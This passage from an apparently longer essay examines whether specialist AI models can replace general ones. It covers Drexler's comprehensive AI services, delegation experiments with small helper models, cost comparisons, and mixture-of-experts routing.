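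Some specialists would have no purpose without a general model. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes small models that work around a large one. One of these, the drafter, exists to predict the next few tokens the large model would write, so that the large model can check them all in a single pass instead of writing them one at a time.

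Other specialists need no general model. The DOOM controller learned from two hours of one person's play, and Stockfish's neural network only evaluates chess positions. In both cases, people interpreted the problem, chose the data and designed the system, so the broad understanding came from them. A service that builds such systems automatically would need another source of that understanding.

A specialist may also need a general model only during development. The clinic's finished classifier, for example, can run without its teacher model. A base model only predicts text, and a builder can stop when its ten hours are up. Drexler was mainly concerned about general agents with open-ended goals, and none of these roles requires one. But relying on a general model during development weakens his claim that nobody would have a strong reason to build an all-purpose system. If good specialists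 start from a general model, companies that sell specialists have a reason to build one, and Barnett's shared-base argument suggests that the reason is strong. Once the model exists, its owner can also sell direct access to it.

### Can narrower services do the development?

In his 2019 report, Drexler divided development into defining what a service should do, designing and implementing it, testing it, deploying it, collecting feedback and upgrading it. A different service could do each part. He expected even a high-level development service to work mostly by delegating to narrower ones, such as services that choose an architecture or a training algorithm. Researchers already had some narrow tools of this kind, such as programs that searched for better network designs, adjusted training settings, or discovered improved rules for updating a network's weights. Drexler conceded that, for some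 time, people would still have to define the options these programs searched through.

He also argued that coordinating work takes different knowledge from doing it. Whoever coordinates the development and operation of a chemical plant needs only a limited part of what its chemists, accountants and engineers know. If so, the coordinator could be another specialist, and no single system would need to know everything.

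The work of building a specialist can be divided among agents, as TrainExplorer does with three. But its reported scores come from running it with GLM-5.2, a general model, so it doesn't show that a narrow system can fill each role.

Gao and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a model with 35 billion weights on recordings of successful builds, and it became about as good at building specialists as GLM-5.2. This suggests that developers can train a smaller model to specialize in building. However, its base was a general model, and the recordings came from leading general models. A specialized builder can therefore replace a general one in daily use, but producing this one took general models.

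Interpreting requests is probably the hardest part of building specialists to do with a narrow system. A program that chooses training settings can be narrow because it has a fixed list of settings and a score to improve. But customers may want to sort letters, inspect welds or schedule ferries, and a service that can turn any of these requests into a usable specification has to know something about each of these fields.

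Drexler can answer that broad knowledge doesn't make a system all-purpose. Like his translation service, an interpreter of requests might know a great deal and still do only one job, writing specifications. That would restrict what the system does, but it would still be able to do many of the language tasks it writes specifications for. A model that can define the clinic's five categories and write correctly labeled example letters can almost certainly sort letters too, so the provider would have to explain to customers why they should wait for a specialist.

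This argument is weaker where describing a task is much easier than doing it. A language model can specify a DOOM controller without being able to choose a move in 114 milliseconds, or a weather model without being able to forecast a storm. For tasks like these, it makes sense for a general system to build a narrow one.

### Drexler's second look

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. In 2023, Drexler compared the report, section by section, with what had happened since. He thought his abstract model still fit quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

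He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single general technology was providing many different ones. He summarized the lesson as "Generality facilitates specialization." Developers adapted general models to particular tasks through further training and prompts, which he thought made the models better, cheaper and more reliable for those tasks.

This reverses the order of development he had described in 2019, in which general ability would come from accumulating narrower services. He also partly withdrew two other arguments. He had argued that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, because developers would have to fit every function into one system. In 2023, he wrote that language models significantly undercut this argument, though not decisively. He had also argued that AGI agents offered no compelling value. He still thought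 AI services reduced the value of such agents, but he now accepted that general agentic systems might be reachable more directly than he had believed, and he considered their development likely.

He still preferred collections of systems and knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable or safer. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, so they would act much like general agents but be easier to monitor, upgrade and control. He now thought stable patterns of delegation were closer to current practice than his earlier, relatively flat picture of tiles on a floor.

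By 2023, Drexler was describing something close to the arrangement in which a general system delegates. He no longer assumed that developers would have to build general ability from narrow systems.

### How much work can a large model hand over?

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues argued that most of the calls an agent makes to a language model are repetitive and narrow. They counted a model as small if it could run on an ordinary consumer device and answer one user quickly, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10 billion weights. They then estimated how many calls specialized small models could reliably handle in three open-source agent frameworks:

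| Framework | What it does | Work they left to large models | Estimated share for small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as architect and engineer | Design decisions, adaptive planning, debugging | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows that use other software | Multi-step reasoning, long conversations | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates ordinary programs by reading the screen | Changing interfaces, unexpected errors | 70% |

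They reached these figures by listing the kinds of call each framework makes and judging which were routine. They did not count calls in real use or replace any of the models, so the percentages are informed guesses.

Belcak and colleagues also proposed a procedure for moving tasks from a general model to small specialized ones. The agent's owner logs its calls to the general model, removes personal information, and uses software to group similar calls. The owner then fine-tunes a small model for each group, with 10,000 to 100,000 logged examples as a rule of thumb, and repeats the process as use changes. The general model therefore does the task thousands of times before the specialist exists. This suits recurring work, but a customer with a new request would not get a specialist any sooner.

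Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, measured how much of a real system's language-model work local models could do. Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system, uses a language model for five tasks: identifying the type of request, classifying the action, writing device commands, planning an automation and writing its code. They tested seven models that can run locally and two hosted Claude models on 280 cases. The best local model, Gemma4 26B, showed no statistically significant difference from either hosted model on four of the five tasks. It was clearly worse at writing code, scoring 80%, compared with 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 100% for Claude Sonnet 5. It may also be worse than Sonnet at device commands, since Sonnet was right in all five cases where only one of the two models was.

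They then tried 46 requests on a working installation and had a person judge the results. With hosted models for everything, 40 requests succeeded and the hosted calls cost $2.47. With a hosted model only for planning and code, 39 succeeded for $0.70. With local models alone, 36 succeeded at no charge apart from the local computer. Most of the saving came from the calls that write device commands, which accounted for 81% of hosted spending in the benchmark because the prompt had to list every device in the building. An estimate based on the percentage of calls, such as Belcak and colleagues', can therefore be a poor guide to the money saved.

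The study offers Drexler some support, because no general model is in charge of Wactorz. Ordinary software decides which call comes next, and sometimes it finds a ready-made automation in a catalogue and needs no new code, much as an existing specialist might already cover a request. But this works because the designers knew in advance the kinds of request a home-automation system would get. The local models were also small general ones with no extra training for these jobs, so the test shows that small models can take over work, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to build specialists for it.

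It also showed that when a user asked for a device the building didn't have, one of the smaller Gemma models issued a command anyway in 87% of cases. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends passing uncertain cases to a large model, as the Walmart system did, but this won't catch such errors if the small model is confident.

### A frontier model with cheap helpers

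In *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), a large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, stays in charge of the whole task. It hands smaller jobs, such as searching code and running tests, to a small model on a local machine. GPT-6.1 Sol reads the small model's short reports, makes the main code changes itself and produces the final result.

On 50 long programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE, this reduced the frontier model's cost from $2.11 to $0.70 per task. The frontier model solved 29 tasks both with and without the helper, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small drop in performance, but the larger tests gave similar results. On 694 search questions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 663 correct answers either way, and using the helper cut the cost to 41% of the original.

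If the user paid for the Qwen model at commercial rates, the total for DeepSWE would be $0.81 per task. Delegation also raised the median time per task from 25 minutes to 38. The saving depends on the leading model. Claude Opus 5.5 does less of the routine work itself, so its cost fell only to 69% of the original.

About three-fifths of the saving came from a short instruction rather than the small model. Claude Code, the coding software that Gu and Lin adapted, already let GPT-6.1 Sol delegate to copies of itself. They added an instruction explaining what to delegate and telling the model to avoid unnecessary steps. The instruction alone cut the cost to 60% of the original, and replacing the copies with the Qwen model then cut it to 33%.

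Gu and Lin trained no models and used small general models as helpers, so their result supports delegation rather than building specialists on request. It also suggests that a specialist would add little here. A much weaker model with 2 billion weights was just as good a helper, with 30 tasks solved at nearly the same cost, although it solved none of the 30 tasks that Gu and Lin gave it to do alone. At commercial rates, the Qwen helper costs about 10 cents per task, so even a specialist that cost nothing to run would save only that much, and a $10,000 build would take about 98,000 tasks to break even. A specialist would be more useful if it made delegation faster or could take over some of the coding that GPT-6.1 Sol does itself.

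Cheap general models can't yet take over that coding, according to *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026). Agents in the study could run a program but not read its code, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol led a team of either more copies of itself or copies of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. When the Luna workers only explored the program and helped to plan, leaving Sol to act on what they found, the team got 47.5% of the improvement that an all-Sol team achieved, for 13.9% of the added cost. When the Luna workers wrote code, the team did worse than Sol working alone and cost more.

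Neither experiment tests Drexler's idea of a narrow coordinator, because a frontier model led every team. They do show that a team's results can depend mainly on a general system even when it delegates much of its work.

### Specialists inside one model

A general model can also divide work internally, as the translation network that Drexler cited did. In such a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a set of experts and a router that chooses among them. For each token, the router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. If x is the vector for the token, the layer computes

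y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x)

where the sum covers only the chosen experts, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The other experts do no work on that token.

Some general models use only part of their weights for each token, which weakens the argument that a general model must waste computing on abilities a task doesn't need. Gemma4 26B has 26 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion per token. An ordinary specialist with 4 billion weights, which uses all of them for each token, is less than a sixth of its size but does about as much arithmetic per token. In general, such a specialist with S weights does roughly S/A times as much arithmetic per token as a general model that uses A of its N weights, not S/N times as much.

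Drexler himself noted that this technique could multiply a model's capacity by 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. One system can therefore get much of the efficiency of specialization, and its owner has only one product to train, sell and maintain.

Specialists can still be cheaper to run. A general model like Gemma4 26B normally has to keep all its experts in memory, because the next token might need any of them. At half a byte per weight, it takes up 13 gigabytes, while a model with 4 billion weights takes up 2. A large provider can spread the cost of that memory over many users, but a hospital running the model on its own small computer can't. A specialist may also need far fewer weights than the general model uses for each token, like the model with 0.6 billion weights that runs small text tasks on a laptop.

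New hardware could increase this advantage. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, of the chip company Exstill, propose a chip designed around a single small-model architecture. Its owner could load new weights for each specialist. They intend the chip to work alongside a frontier model rather than replace it. They estimate that it would use 690 times less energy per token than an Nvidia B300 running a small model of similar quality for the same twelve users. But nobody has made the chip yet, and the figures come from simulations by Exstill, which hopes to sell it.

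A provider can't take a medical expert out of most current general models and sell it separately, because the components called "experts" mostly don't specialize by subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) recounts an analysis of Mixtral, an earlier open model, which found that the choice of expert depended more on grammar than on topic. A repeat of the analysis on a newer model again found little preference for whole subjects. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that work on text from every field. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds some specialization by subject in individual neurons, but these are mixed together inside experts that also serve other subjects.

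*EMO* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that its parts could work separately. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, each token can go to any expert. EMO's router first picks a group of experts for a whole document, and every token in that document has to use experts from the group. Since a document usually stays on one subject, the groups come to specialize without anyone labeling the training data by field. The aim is to let a provider run one group alone for work in that group's field, while the full model remains a good general system. A clinic could then get a smaller medical model by running only the medical experts from a general one, but someone would have to train the general model first.
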